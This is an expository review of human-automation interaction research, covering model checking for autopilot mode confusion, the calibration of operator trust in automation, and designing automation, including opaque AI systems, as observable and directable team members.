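An interface can also surprise people whose idea of how the machine works is reasonable but wrong. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how a computer could search for such cases. Model checking explores every state a system can reach and tests whether some condition always holds. Rushby applied it to an autopilot and a pilot's likely picture of how that autopilot works, to see whether the two could ever disagree.

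The example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen altitude. Just after 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a different climb mode. Three seconds later the autopilot, now close enough to its target, automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, so neither function was active to stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

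The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked, and then levelled the aircraft off at about 5,500 feet. In fact, altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the aircraft could now overshoot was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the display.

Rushby wrote down two beliefs that a pilot might plausibly hold. One was that the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs, while altitude capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The other was that altitude capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. Rushby then described the autopilot in a few short rules, such as "when the aircraft is near the target and capture is armed, enter levelling-off mode and disarm capture". Rushby required the beliefs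 and the rules to agree at all times on whether the aircraft would stop at the target altitude.

A program called Murφ tried the rules in every possible order and found a three-step sequence that leaves the pilot's understanding at odds with the autopilot's behavior. The pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft gets near the target altitude, and the pilot selects a climb mode. The pilot still expects the climb to be limited, but the autopilot now has no limit.

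Nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly, but Rushby didn't think this mattered much. He wanted to find designs likely to cause errors, and a design that conflicts with a natural expectation deserves attention whoever holds it. Testing a design with pilots is more realistic than checking it against a pair of written beliefs, but test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby reported that in other fields, searching a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system.

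The demonstration is limited because Rushby already knew about the surprise and chose what to put in the model accordingly. Rushby also did not know whether the rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot. The example shows that the method can find a problem of this kind, but not that it can find one nobody had suspected.

### What later work added

Later researchers extended these checks from the machine's modes to what people do with them. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews this work. Some researchers looked for faults in the interface alone. Campos and Harrison, for example, modelled a pump that delivers medicine into a vein and checked whether the top line of its screen always showed when medicine was flowing. They found that pressing a function key could replace the message while the pump was still running.

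Other researchers added a model of the operator's task. In one of Bolton's own examples, a driver sets the cruise control, speeds up to get ahead of a merging car, and stays at the higher speed. When a traffic light turns red, the driver takes their foot off the accelerator. The car slows only to the speed set on the cruise control and goes through the red light. The cruise control works as designed, and each of the driver's actions is reasonable. Checking the cruise control's modes alone might not have found the problem, because it depends on the order of the driver's actions.

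A few projects also modelled the limits of human memory. Javaux started with a simulated user who knew everything needed to operate an autopilot, then let rarely used knowledge fade. The forgetting led to mode confusion in rare conditions. An interface that passes the check for a perfectly trained pilot can therefore still fail when the check accounts for forgetting.

All these methods become harder to use as models grow, because each added part multiplies the number of possible combinations. Ten two-way switches have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Continuous quantities, such as speed, are even harder to handle. In 2013, according to Bolton and colleagues, the available techniques could handle no more than about half a dozen of them. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* describes one way around this problem, using an incident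 on Tarom flight 381 in which an automatic speed protection on an Airbus surprised the crew. Model checking alone had difficulty with such a system, so the researchers combined it with simulation, which covers fewer possibilities but handles complicated machines better.

Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, tried to generate the smallest safe user model for an autopilot based on the Boeing 777's. The model had to allow "full control", which roughly means that the operator always knows which commands are available and never sees the machine do something that the user model rules out. The full autopilot model was too large to analyse. A fragment covering parts of the speed and heading controls, with only a few values for each, had 7,680 states, and the smallest user model for it had 25.

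That is a large reduction, but 25 states are still a lot to keep in mind, and the fragment was a small part of the autopilot. Combéfis also examined how the result changed with the values on display. Showing the target airspeed shrank the user model from 25 states to 21. Showing the selected heading instead enlarged it to 146, presumably because the model then had to account for changes in that value too. When the display showed nearly everything about the system, the user model had a single state, since the operator could read off which commands were available and had nothing to remember. But the operator then had far more to read. The display had 1,425 possible readings, and the model had 10,270 transitions instead of 180.

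### What the method takes for granted

Heymann and Degani assume that the machine is deterministic, so that the same event in the same state always leads to the same next state. They also assume that the engineers' description of the machine is complete. If the description leaves out a transition, the procedure will produce an interface that is correct for the machine as described, but not necessarily for the real one.

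This view assumes that the designer knows the tasks in advance, and this assumption matters most in the dispute with those who would teach operators the mechanism. The five-state display is correct for a driver who only needs to know the speed. A driver towing a heavy trailer up a steep hill may also want to know the torque mode, but the display merges M1 with M2. Designers could add this task to the specification and run the procedure again, but only if they had thought of it. In a situation they did not foresee, a correct and succinct interface may omit information the operator needs.

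The procedure also does not cover attention, because Heymann and Degani deliberately left human cognitive limits to other methods. In Rushby's example, the display did distinguish between armed and disarmed altitude capture, so a pilot with perfect knowledge and unlimited attention could have followed every change. But the captain had only a tenth of a second to notice that three letters had disappeared. Bolton and colleagues found little or no work on how to derive workload, situation awareness or trust from such checks, and recommended combining the checks with simulations and experiments on people.

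### Machines that learn their behaviour

These assumptions suit automation whose rules an engineer has written, but they fit much less well when a system has learned its behaviour from examples, as a neural network does. For example, a neural network that checks X-rays for broken bones could receive any possible X-ray as input, and no engineer has written down a manageable list of its states and the transitions between them.

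The specification classes are a bigger problem. In the transmission, every state belongs to a known speed. A doctor using the X-ray system most needs to know whether its present answer is right, so the two classes would be "right" and "wrong". Nobody can sort all future X-rays into these classes beforehand, and anyone who could would not need the system. The doctor may manage with rougher distinctions, such as whether the image comes from a child or an adult, if the system is known to be less accurate for one of them. This would help the doctor judge how likely an answer is to be right, but the system could still be right about one child's X-ray and wrong about another's, so the two X-rays would not count as compatible.

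Learned systems are also often not deterministic. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A developer can switch this randomness off, but that doesn't help users predict how the system will answer a question it hasn't had before. Developers also replace or retrain learned systems, and a user's mental model that was accurate for the old version may be wrong for the new one.

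Heymann and Degani's procedure still works for the ordinary software around a learned system. An AI agent that handles someone's email may be allowed to send messages or only to draft them, and it may be working or waiting for approval. Programmers define these states, so they can use the procedure to check that the display always shows the user which ones apply. This would prevent a user from approving a "draft" that the agent then sends. It would not show whether the message was any good, and the display could offer at best an estimate of that.

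## The view that well-matched trust can replace understanding

An operator can learn how far to rely on a machine even when nobody can list its states. People do this with one another. A hospital manager, for example, can't watch every operation or follow a surgeon's reasoning, but still has to decide which surgeon should do which operation. Lee and See draw on research into such relationships, in which trust replaces supervision when direct observation is impractical. They argue that trust plays the same part with automation, guiding reliance when a machine is too complex to understand completely and when a situation calls for something no procedure covers.

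Lee and See think that trust in this sense depends partly on how people reason about a machine's record and sort machines into familiar categories, but that feelings have the strongest influence. An operator who has grown uneasy about a controller will check it more often, without having estimated the chance that it will fail. Feelings help when there is no time to reason, but they can respond to things unrelated to the machine's ability. In one study they describe, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Trust can therefore substitute for understanding only when it matches what the machine can do.

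### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the information that supports trust into three kinds, which Lee and Moray distinguished in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A driver might trust adaptive cruise control because it has kept a safe distance for a year (performance), because it measures the gap by radar, which works in fog (process), or because its makers intended it for motorways and the car is on one (purpose).

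People also infer one basis of trust from another. A driver who knows that the makers designed the system for motorways can guess, without trying it there, that it will do badly on a roundabout. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. If a driver trusts the system only because it has worked for a year without trouble, one sudden failure may destroy that trust. A driver who knows that the radar can lose the vehicle ahead on a sharp bend can attribute the same failure to the bend and keep trusting the system on straight roads.

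Lee and See keep a role for understanding, since process is a kind of understanding. They want designers to show intermediate results in a form that operators can follow, and they want training to cover the mechanisms that govern the machine's behaviour. Others also want operators taught the mechanism, but Lee and See treat it as only one source of evidence about when to rely on the machine. An operator who can't follow the algorithm may still have a good record of its performance, or a clear statement of what it is for.

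The more a system's capability varies, the more finely trust has to follow it. Suppose the cruise control handles nearly everything in dry weather but often loses track of the car ahead in heavy rain. A driver whose trust barely changes between the two conditions has poor resolution. A driver who trusts the system to keep its distance but not to keep the car in its lane shows functional specificity. Lee and See add temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. When it is low, trust lags, so a driver may trust the system too much when the rain starts and too little when it stops.

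### Milk, pumps and distrust

In a 1987 paper on decision aids, Muir adapted psychologists' theories of trust between people to cover trust in machines. Muir expected this trust to grow in stages. People would first judge whether a machine's actions were predictable, then whether it was dependable in general, and finally have faith that it would cope with situations they had not yet seen.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested these ideas with a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiment. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk is burnt and discarded, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator adjusts the heating by hand and can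 either set the pump's rate or leave it to an automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible.

The researchers introduced faults into the pump and its display. The pump could deliver the flow requested, a flow that was wrong by a constant proportion, or a flow that was wrong by a varying amount. The display could report the flow correctly or be wrong in the same two ways, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's version of the experiment, the constant error was 10 per cent. The varying error was random with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, so it was usually smaller than 2 per cent. Participants rated their trust on a set of scales, and the simulation recorded how long they left the pump on automatic and how often they adjusted it themselves.

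Muir and Moray found that people used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. People also watched trusted automation less, which can turn into complacency. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

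These results come from a small group, and the repeats agree with them only in part.

| | Original experiment | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Errors that lowered overall trust in the pump | In its response and its display | In its display | In its display |
| Correlation between trust and time on automatic | Strong | 0.31 | 0.09 |
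| Best predictor of trust, from early to late | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

In the original experiment, trust began with faith, the reverse of what Muir expected. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work, so at first they had only its purpose to go on. But the reversal did not recur in Jieun Lee's repeats of the experiment, the first of which Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) published as *Revisiting human-machine trust*.

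The link between trust and use matters more for the view that trust guides reliance. The correlation between them was 0.09, which is close to no relation, while a correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Self-confidence, which Jieun Lee also measured in the second repeat, may be one reason the correlation was so weak. In 49 of the 90 sessions that Lee analysed, their self-confidence exceeded their trust. They left the pump on automatic for 25 per cent of the time in those sessions, compared with 31 per cent in the 33 sessions where trust was higher. This is a modest difference in the expected direction.

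### Inertia and self-confidence

Lee and Moray used a version of the plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could run by hand or leave on automatic. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), covers four experiments with such a plant. In the first, trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered gradually after the fault had gone, so the effect lasted several trials. Lee and See call this slowness to change "inertia".

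Lee and Moray described trust with a time-series model, which predicts each trial partly from the one before. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the equation as:

Trust(*t*) = φ₁ Trust(*t*−1) + A₁ Performance(*t*) + A₂ Fault(*t*) + A₂φ₃ Fault(*t*−1) + *a*(*t*)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t*−1 the previous one, the φs and As are weights the researchers estimate from the data, and *a*(*t*) is random variation. The weight φ₁ carries trust over from one trial to the next. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) uses a simpler rule with the same effect. If new evidence and old trust count equally, and an operator with trust of 80 out of 100 sees the machine perform one trial at a level that merits only 40, trust falls to 60. If the machine's performance then merits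 80 again, trust rises to 70, 75 and 77.5 over the next three trials. Some inertia is sensible, since one bad result should not cancel a long good record, but it leaves the operator too trusting when a machine has just begun to fail.

Lee and Moray's 1994 model predicts reliance rather than trust. It has terms for how much the operator used the automation on the previous trial, the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control. In outline:

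Use(*t*) = φ Use(*t*−1) + A [Trust(*t*) − Self-confidence(*t*)] + Bias + *e*(*t*)

Suppose that φ is 0.5, A is 1, and two operators both have a bias of 15 points towards automatic control. Both have trust of 70, but one has self-confidence of 50 and the other 40. A lasting fault then lowers the trust of both to 40. Leaving out random variation, the equation gives the following percentages of time on automatic:

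| | Before the fault | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence of 50 | 70% | 40% | 25% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Self-confidence of 40 | 90% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% | 30% |

The operators trust the machine equally, yet one always uses it 20 points more than the other. Both take several trials to act fully on their new opinion of it. Self-confidence can be misplaced. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated aid, although the aid was modelled on their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

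In John Lee's second experiment, the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Trust was only partly responsible for this close fit, because the model also has a term for previous use. People often repeat what they did on the previous trial, and this term captures that whatever their reason. The third experiment strengthens the case, since the model also described people's behaviour under different faults. But such a model can predict misuse as well as appropriate reliance, so a good fit shows that operators follow their trust without showing whether that trust is justified.

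Later researchers have changed the model. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that failures lower trust much more than successes raise it, and *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) allows for this by using different equations for different conditions. In an experiment with 24 people and a simulated orange-juice plant, participants typically spent a whole trial under either automatic or manual control, so Gao and Lee assumed that people switch only when the gap between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold.

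In Lee and See's model, distrust can persist because an operator who has switched off an automatic pump can't find out whether it has improved without using it again. They suggest that this may be one reason why trust in Lee and Moray's plant didn't recover fully when reliability did. For the same reason, a small initial difference in trust between two operators can grow if one switches the automation on and sees it work while the other never tries it.

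Better information can shorten the lag. In the orange-juice experiment, some participants heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee report that the sound brought trust closer to the automation's real capability and reduced trust's inertia. The sound conveyed the plant's current state but did not explain how the controllers worked.

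### Faults that operators can predict

A pump that always delivers 10 per cent more than the operator requests is easy to use once the operator knows about the error. To get 22 litres a second, the operator asks for 20. If the pump is wrong by a smaller but random amount, no request reliably gives the right flow, so the operator has to check it every time. This helps explain why a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large constant one, a finding that Lee and See take from Muir and Moray and from a later study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh.

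It also explains why people keep using automation they know is faulty. Lee and See cite work by Victor Riley in which people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. When a fault persists, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. Understanding here can mean just knowing what the fault does. The pump's operator needs to know about the 10 per cent error, but not whether a valve or a sensor causes it. The cause matters if the fault might change, because an operator who knew that a valve was wearing out would expect the error to grow.

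Jieun Lee's repeats support this account only for the display. In the first, a randomly wrong display lowered average trust to 75 out of 100, from 83 with a correct one. Errors in the pump's own response, whether constant or random, made no clear difference to overall trust. Yet the constant error reduced the plant's output more, with an average score of 90.8 per cent compared with 95.1 per cent for the random error. Trust fell most clearly with the randomly wrong display, which had no detectable effect on the score. If people's trust responds more to visible oddities than to errors that reduce output, it can be a poor guide to when to rely on automation, even when they pay close attention.

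### Knowing where an aid fails

Suppose an aid gives advice on 1,000 cases. It is right in 95 per cent of the 800 routine cases and 50 per cent of the 200 unusual ones, or 86 per cent overall. The operator working alone is right in 80 per cent of each kind.

| What the operator does | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 640 | 160 | 800 (80%) |
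| Accepts all the advice | 760 | 100 | 860 (86%) |
| Accepts a random 86% of it | 743.2 | 108.4 | 851.6 (about 85%) |
| Accepts it only in routine cases | 760 | 160 | 920 (92%) |

As in the earlier example of 100 instructions, knowing only the aid's average doesn't help. Knowing where the aid fails raises the results to 92 per cent, better than either the aid or the operator could do alone. The operator only has to recognise the unusual cases where the aid fails, not understand why it fails in them.

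That recognition need not be perfect. In an unusual case, the operator is right 80 per cent of the time and the aid 50, so overriding the aid gains 0.3 of a correct answer on average. Overriding it in a routine case mistaken for an unusual one loses 0.15. Overriding therefore increases the number of correct answers as long as the operator mistakes fewer than two routine cases for unusual ones for each unusual case spotted. An operator who spots half the unusual cases and makes no such mistakes gets 890 right.

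The gain also depends on the operator's ability. If the operator were right in only 50 per cent of unusual cases, taking those cases over from the aid would achieve nothing, and at 40 per cent it would do harm. So the operator has to know where they are better than the aid, which takes well-matched self-confidence as well as well-matched trust.

Lee and See mention several ways of helping operators tell the cases apart. In one experiment, researchers used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. In another, training helped air traffic controllers match their trust to the situations in which a decision aid was reliable. Hearsay also affects trust, for better or worse. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this,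 even though it made the alarm no more reliable.

### Trustworthy and "trustable" automation

Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if it helps people rely on it appropriately, through trust that is well calibrated and has high resolution and specificity. The two can conflict because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that simpler but less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice, but they leave the question of when to further research.

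The 1,000 cases show how this could happen. Suppose the operator can't tell the unusual cases from the routine ones, and so can do no better than accept all of the more capable aid's advice, which gives 860 right answers. A simpler aid is right in only 90 per cent of routine cases and 50 per cent of unusual ones, or 820 in total, but it works by rules that make the unusual cases easy to spot. The operator accepts its advice in the 800 routine cases, which gives 720 right answers, and handles the other 200 alone, which gives 160. Together they get 880 right, 20 more than with the more capable aid.

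The simpler aid would no longer be worth having if the complex aid improved enough. If the complex aid were right in 99 per cent of routine cases, accepting all its answers would give 892 right answers. The case for simplicity is therefore strongest where the complex aid is only a little better, or where the operator is much better than the aid at the cases it gets wrong. The case for simplicity also assumes that people who can see how an aid works will use this to spot its errors. They might just feel more confident in it, since an explanation can make people trust an aid more than its accuracy justifies. For this reason, Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

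### Handlers and opaque AI

Many current AI systems are too complex for anyone to follow their reasoning in detail, and a simpler system may not do the same job. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people can still work well with these complex systems if they begin by treating them somewhat as they treat dogs. Wood focuses mainly on professionals in fields such as medicine and war, where mistakes can quickly kill people, and argues that they should think of themselves as "handlers" of autonomous and opaque systems rather than "users" or "deployers".

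The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because nobody can explain in detail how a search dog picks out one scent among many, and its handler doesn't need to. Through long practice with the dog, the handler learns what its signals mean, which conditions it works badly in, and when to stop relying on it. The resulting trust has high resolution and specificity, and is based almost entirely on performance. Wood also wants the change of role to make responsibility clearer, so that a handler remains answerable for what the system does even when nobody could have followed its reasoning.

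Wood thinks some unpredictability is unavoidable, because a system that adapts to its surroundings with incomplete knowledge will rarely be wholly predictable. Following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood also separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A targeting system might find and hit vehicles reliably without accounting for nearby civilians, while another might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. A single trust score would hide this difference. Which system deserves more trust depends on the mission, so peacekeepers might distrust a drone that an army would trust when fighting another army.

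The handler approach has most difficulty with rare failures. If a system fails badly once in 1,000 cases, a handler who has worked with it through 1,000 cases has about a 37 per cent chance of never having seen it fail. After 3,000 cases the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but a typical handler will still have seen only about three failures, too few to learn what they have in common. These figures also assume that the handler recognises every failure, whereas a doctor, for example, may not learn for months, if at all, that a system missed a tumour.

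Trainers can stage failures, as dog trainers hide scents in difficult places, and a handler could see more unusual cases in a week than in years of work. This would help with the failures that trainers know about. For failures nobody has anticipated, the handler has only the system's good past performance to go on. Someone who knew that a system had learned only from scans of adults could at least be wary the first time it received a child's scan.

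Wood accepts that the analogy fails in places and treats it as a starting point, from which people should later remove whatever doesn't suit machines. Some differences make it harder to judge when to trust an AI system than when to trust a dog. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years and can often see that a dog is tired, frightened or distracted, but an AI system can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A handler's experience with a dog stays useful because the dog's abilities change fairly slowly, whereas a developer can replace an AI model overnight. A flaw in a widely used model also reaches everyone who works with it, not just one handler as with a badly trained dog, and that includes people whose long experience has given them no reason to expect the flaw.

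## The view that automation must behave like a team member

Wood's handlers learn to read whatever signs an opaque system gives. Other researchers want designers to supply those signs deliberately, and to let operators act on them without switching the machine off. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) began with what people need from one another when they work together, and asked how far machines could provide it.

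This view concerns joint activity, in which what each party does depends on what the others do. Johnson and Vera (2019) compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. The notes may be the same, but each player in a duet also has to follow the other and be easy to follow.

### Four requirements and ten challenges

Klein and colleagues think joint activity first requires an agreement to cooperate, often unspoken, which they call the Basic Compact. It commits each party to work towards shared goals, correct misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal driving.

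The parties must also be able to predict one another, since nobody can plan their part without some idea of what the others will do. They must be able to redirect one another when conditions or priorities change. They also need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

Showing everyone the same information does not create common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a particular staff member had noticed it, and so called that person to make sure.

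An automated system would have to manage the ten challenges to meet these requirements. The table below groups them roughly under the four headings, with examples for an imaginary robot that delivers supplies in a hospital.

| Requirement | Challenges for the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to cooperate | Accept the joint goals and signal when it can't take part; help keep the cost of coordination down | The robot reports that its battery won't last the round, but doesn't send nurses a message at every corridor |
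| Mutual predictability | Be predictable; model what the others intend and are doing | It keeps to familiar routes, and recognises that a nurse pushing a bed is heading for the lift |
| Ability to redirect | Accept direction; negotiate goals; let people and machines revise plans together | A nurse can change the order of deliveries, and the robot proposes a new schedule when two wards need it at once |
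| Common ground | Reveal its status and intentions; interpret others' signals; help direct attention | It shows where it is going next, stops at a raised hand, and points out that an urgent item is missing |

Meeting one challenge can make another harder. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes less predictable, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to the machine. Coordination also takes time and effort, which people have least of when something is going wrong. Woods and Sarter found that operators have to monitor and communicate more as trouble in the underlying process grows, so a machine that is awkward to deal with is most burdensome in an emergency.

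### A warning in time to act

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) identified two basic needs, observability and directability. Users have to be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. Meeting these needs is different from explaining an algorithm, as an accident in 1997 shows.

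Comair flight 3272, a turboprop airliner, was approaching Detroit with its autopilot on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the wings, perhaps too thin for the pilots to notice. *Embraer EMB-120RT*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the last moments. The aircraft was turning left at 4,000 feet. As its bank passed 23 degrees, the autopilot moved the control wheel to the right to stop the roll, but the bank kept increasing. It passed 45 degrees, the stall warning activated, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled rapidly to 140 degrees, most of the way to upside down, and dived into a field. All 29 people on board died.

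The autopilot appeared to have worked normally. But the NTSB found that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt that holding the wheel to the right took more and more force, and would have changed their speed or taken other action before losing control. With the autopilot on, they may not have noticed the aircraft's gradual deterioration. In such cases the crew takes over late, unprepared, and with the aircraft already in difficulty, which Woods and Sarter call a "bumpy transfer of control."

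A complete explanation of how an autopilot calculates its corrections would be the same on every flight, but the crew needed to know that on this flight the correction was growing and no longer working. The last of Wiener's three questions, what the automation will do next, was the urgent one because the autopilot was about to hand over an aircraft that was rolling out of control.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the regulator's inadequate standards for flight in icing and its failure to require safe minimum airspeeds. It also criticised the crew for flying so slowly in icing with the flaps retracted. Still, it found that a warning when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's command limit might have helped the pilots avoid the upset, and it recommended that airliners with autopilots sound such a warning.

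Klein and colleagues doubt that fixed thresholds are enough, because in practice the alarm tends to come too early or too late. A bank of 23 degrees is normal in a turn, so an alarm set there would keep sounding on normal flights, while one set just short of 45 degrees would leave almost no time to react. A better sign on flight 3272 was that the wheel was turned right while the bank to the left kept growing. To detect that, a system has to compare its correction with the result. Woods and Sarter want feedback to build up in stages as a machine approaches its limits, but they don't say how a designer should define "having trouble" for a machine that hasn't yet failed.

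Noticing a problem is also of limited use to an operator who can only respond by taking over completely. Woods and Sarter object to designs in which either the machine or the human does the whole job. In these designs, the operator doesn't know what the machine is doing until things go badly, and then has to work without its help. They want operators to be able to change part of what the automation is doing and leave the rest running.

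### What each party must observe, predict and direct

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a procedure, called interdependence analysis, for turning "teamwork" into specifications designers can build from. Designers divide a task into subtasks and list what each one requires, such as sensing or decision-making. They then rate whether each possible performer can meet each requirement reliably, less than reliably, only in part or not at all. They also rate whether another team member could help, and whether that help would be essential, make success more reliable or just save effort.

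The kinds of help a designer chooses to support determine the requirements. Johnson and colleagues take an example from earlier work by the roboticist Terrence Fong. A robot can steer round obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive through one, which a human can often judge better. To help, the human has to see the obstacle, the answer has to change what the robot does, and the human has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds. Fong's solution was a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question, which a person could answer without knowing how the robot's vision worked.

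Johnson and colleagues used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot remotely, with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose. The table applies the method to three parts of that task, using features of the system Johnson and colleagues built.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Observe | Predict | Direct |
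|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Operator only | Operator: live video. Robot: the hose's position, once the operator has marked it | Operator: that the robot will use the marked position to plan where to stand | Operator: drag a virtual hose to the right place |
| Position the hand | Either, but neither with full reliability | Operator: where the hand and hose are | Operator: whether the arm can reach a position, which a virtual arm shows in green or red before any movement | Operator: drag the virtual arm |
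| Check the grasp | Operator only | Operator: the scene from any angle, because the hand hides the hose | Operator: which action comes next | Operator: pause, change, repeat or skip an action |

The last row comes from the team's attempts to automate the grasp and lift. Their first version was a script that ran from start to finish. It failed often because the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. Next they let the operator step through the script and see each action coming, but an operator who spotted a mistake could only abort and write a new script. The version that worked also let the operator change the actions.

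In the competition's five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and only half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed to complete their task, but the operator recovered every time. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through the virtual arm and the other 1 per cent by moving individual joints. Without those joint commands, the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed the joint control.

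The team came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up, whose robot fell as often. This is encouraging, but the competition did not isolate the effect of the design method, because the entrants also differed in their programmers and software. Johnson and colleagues were also judging their own approach, and they concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method.

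Like Heymann and Degani's procedure, interdependence analysis requires someone to list the subtasks beforehand. Unlike that procedure, it encourages designers to keep several ways of doing each subtask, which may give the operator something to try when an unlisted problem arises. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough information and control for the chosen forms of help, and warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

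### Shared mental models

People who know a job and each other well can coordinate with few words. Psychologists explain this by a shared mental model, which is knowledge that team members have in common, or that fits together well enough for each to anticipate the others. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) divides the model into knowledge of the task, the equipment, what each member knows and can do, and who does what and when. The members don't all have to know the same things. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another gathers data, an AI agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. The statistician doesn't need to be able to write the code, but has to know what the agent was trying to do and what still needs checking.

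Research has repeatedly linked shared mental models with better performance in human teams, but the evidence for teams that include machines is thinner. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, 2020), 36 people each played an astronaut in a virtual spacecraft, plotting landmarks on a map while working with two robots to repair damaged fuel tubes. For some participants the robots shared one store of knowledge, and for the others each robot had its own. The teams whose robots shared knowledge did significantly better. However, the experiment did not compare differences in what the human understood. It is therefore good evidence for letting machines pool what they know, but little evidence on whether people and machines need to model one another.

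*Let's Think Together!* compared three-member teams with no, one or two AI members in a simulated emergency service that had to share out scarce resources. Shared understanding developed in much the same way in all-human and mixed teams, and communication sped it up. Stating shared goals explicitly and talking about actions especially helped the mixed teams, which suggests that people working with machines need to spell out more of what human colleagues might take for granted. However, the machine's half of a shared mental model is hard to measure. A 2025 review, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, notes that one study of mixed teams was limited because the researchers had no way to evaluate the agents' mental models.

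A team's performance can depend on what people believe about a teammate as well as on what the teammate can do. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports an experiment in which a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI member of some teams. These teams did worse overall than openly human teams. The difference was not statistically significant on easy tasks (P = 0.44), but it grew as the tasks became harder, and the openly human teams also improved more with practice. No AI was playing, so poor AI performance can't explain the gap, but the expert may have behaved differently while posing as an AI.

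A team can also share a wrong mental model. *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024) found that teams picked up an AI assistant's vocabulary even when they recognised that it was unhelpful and did not trust it. The assistant changed what the teams discussed and how closely their members' mental models matched. Close agreement within a team is therefore weak evidence that its members understand the situation, particularly if they all learned their terms from the same assistant.

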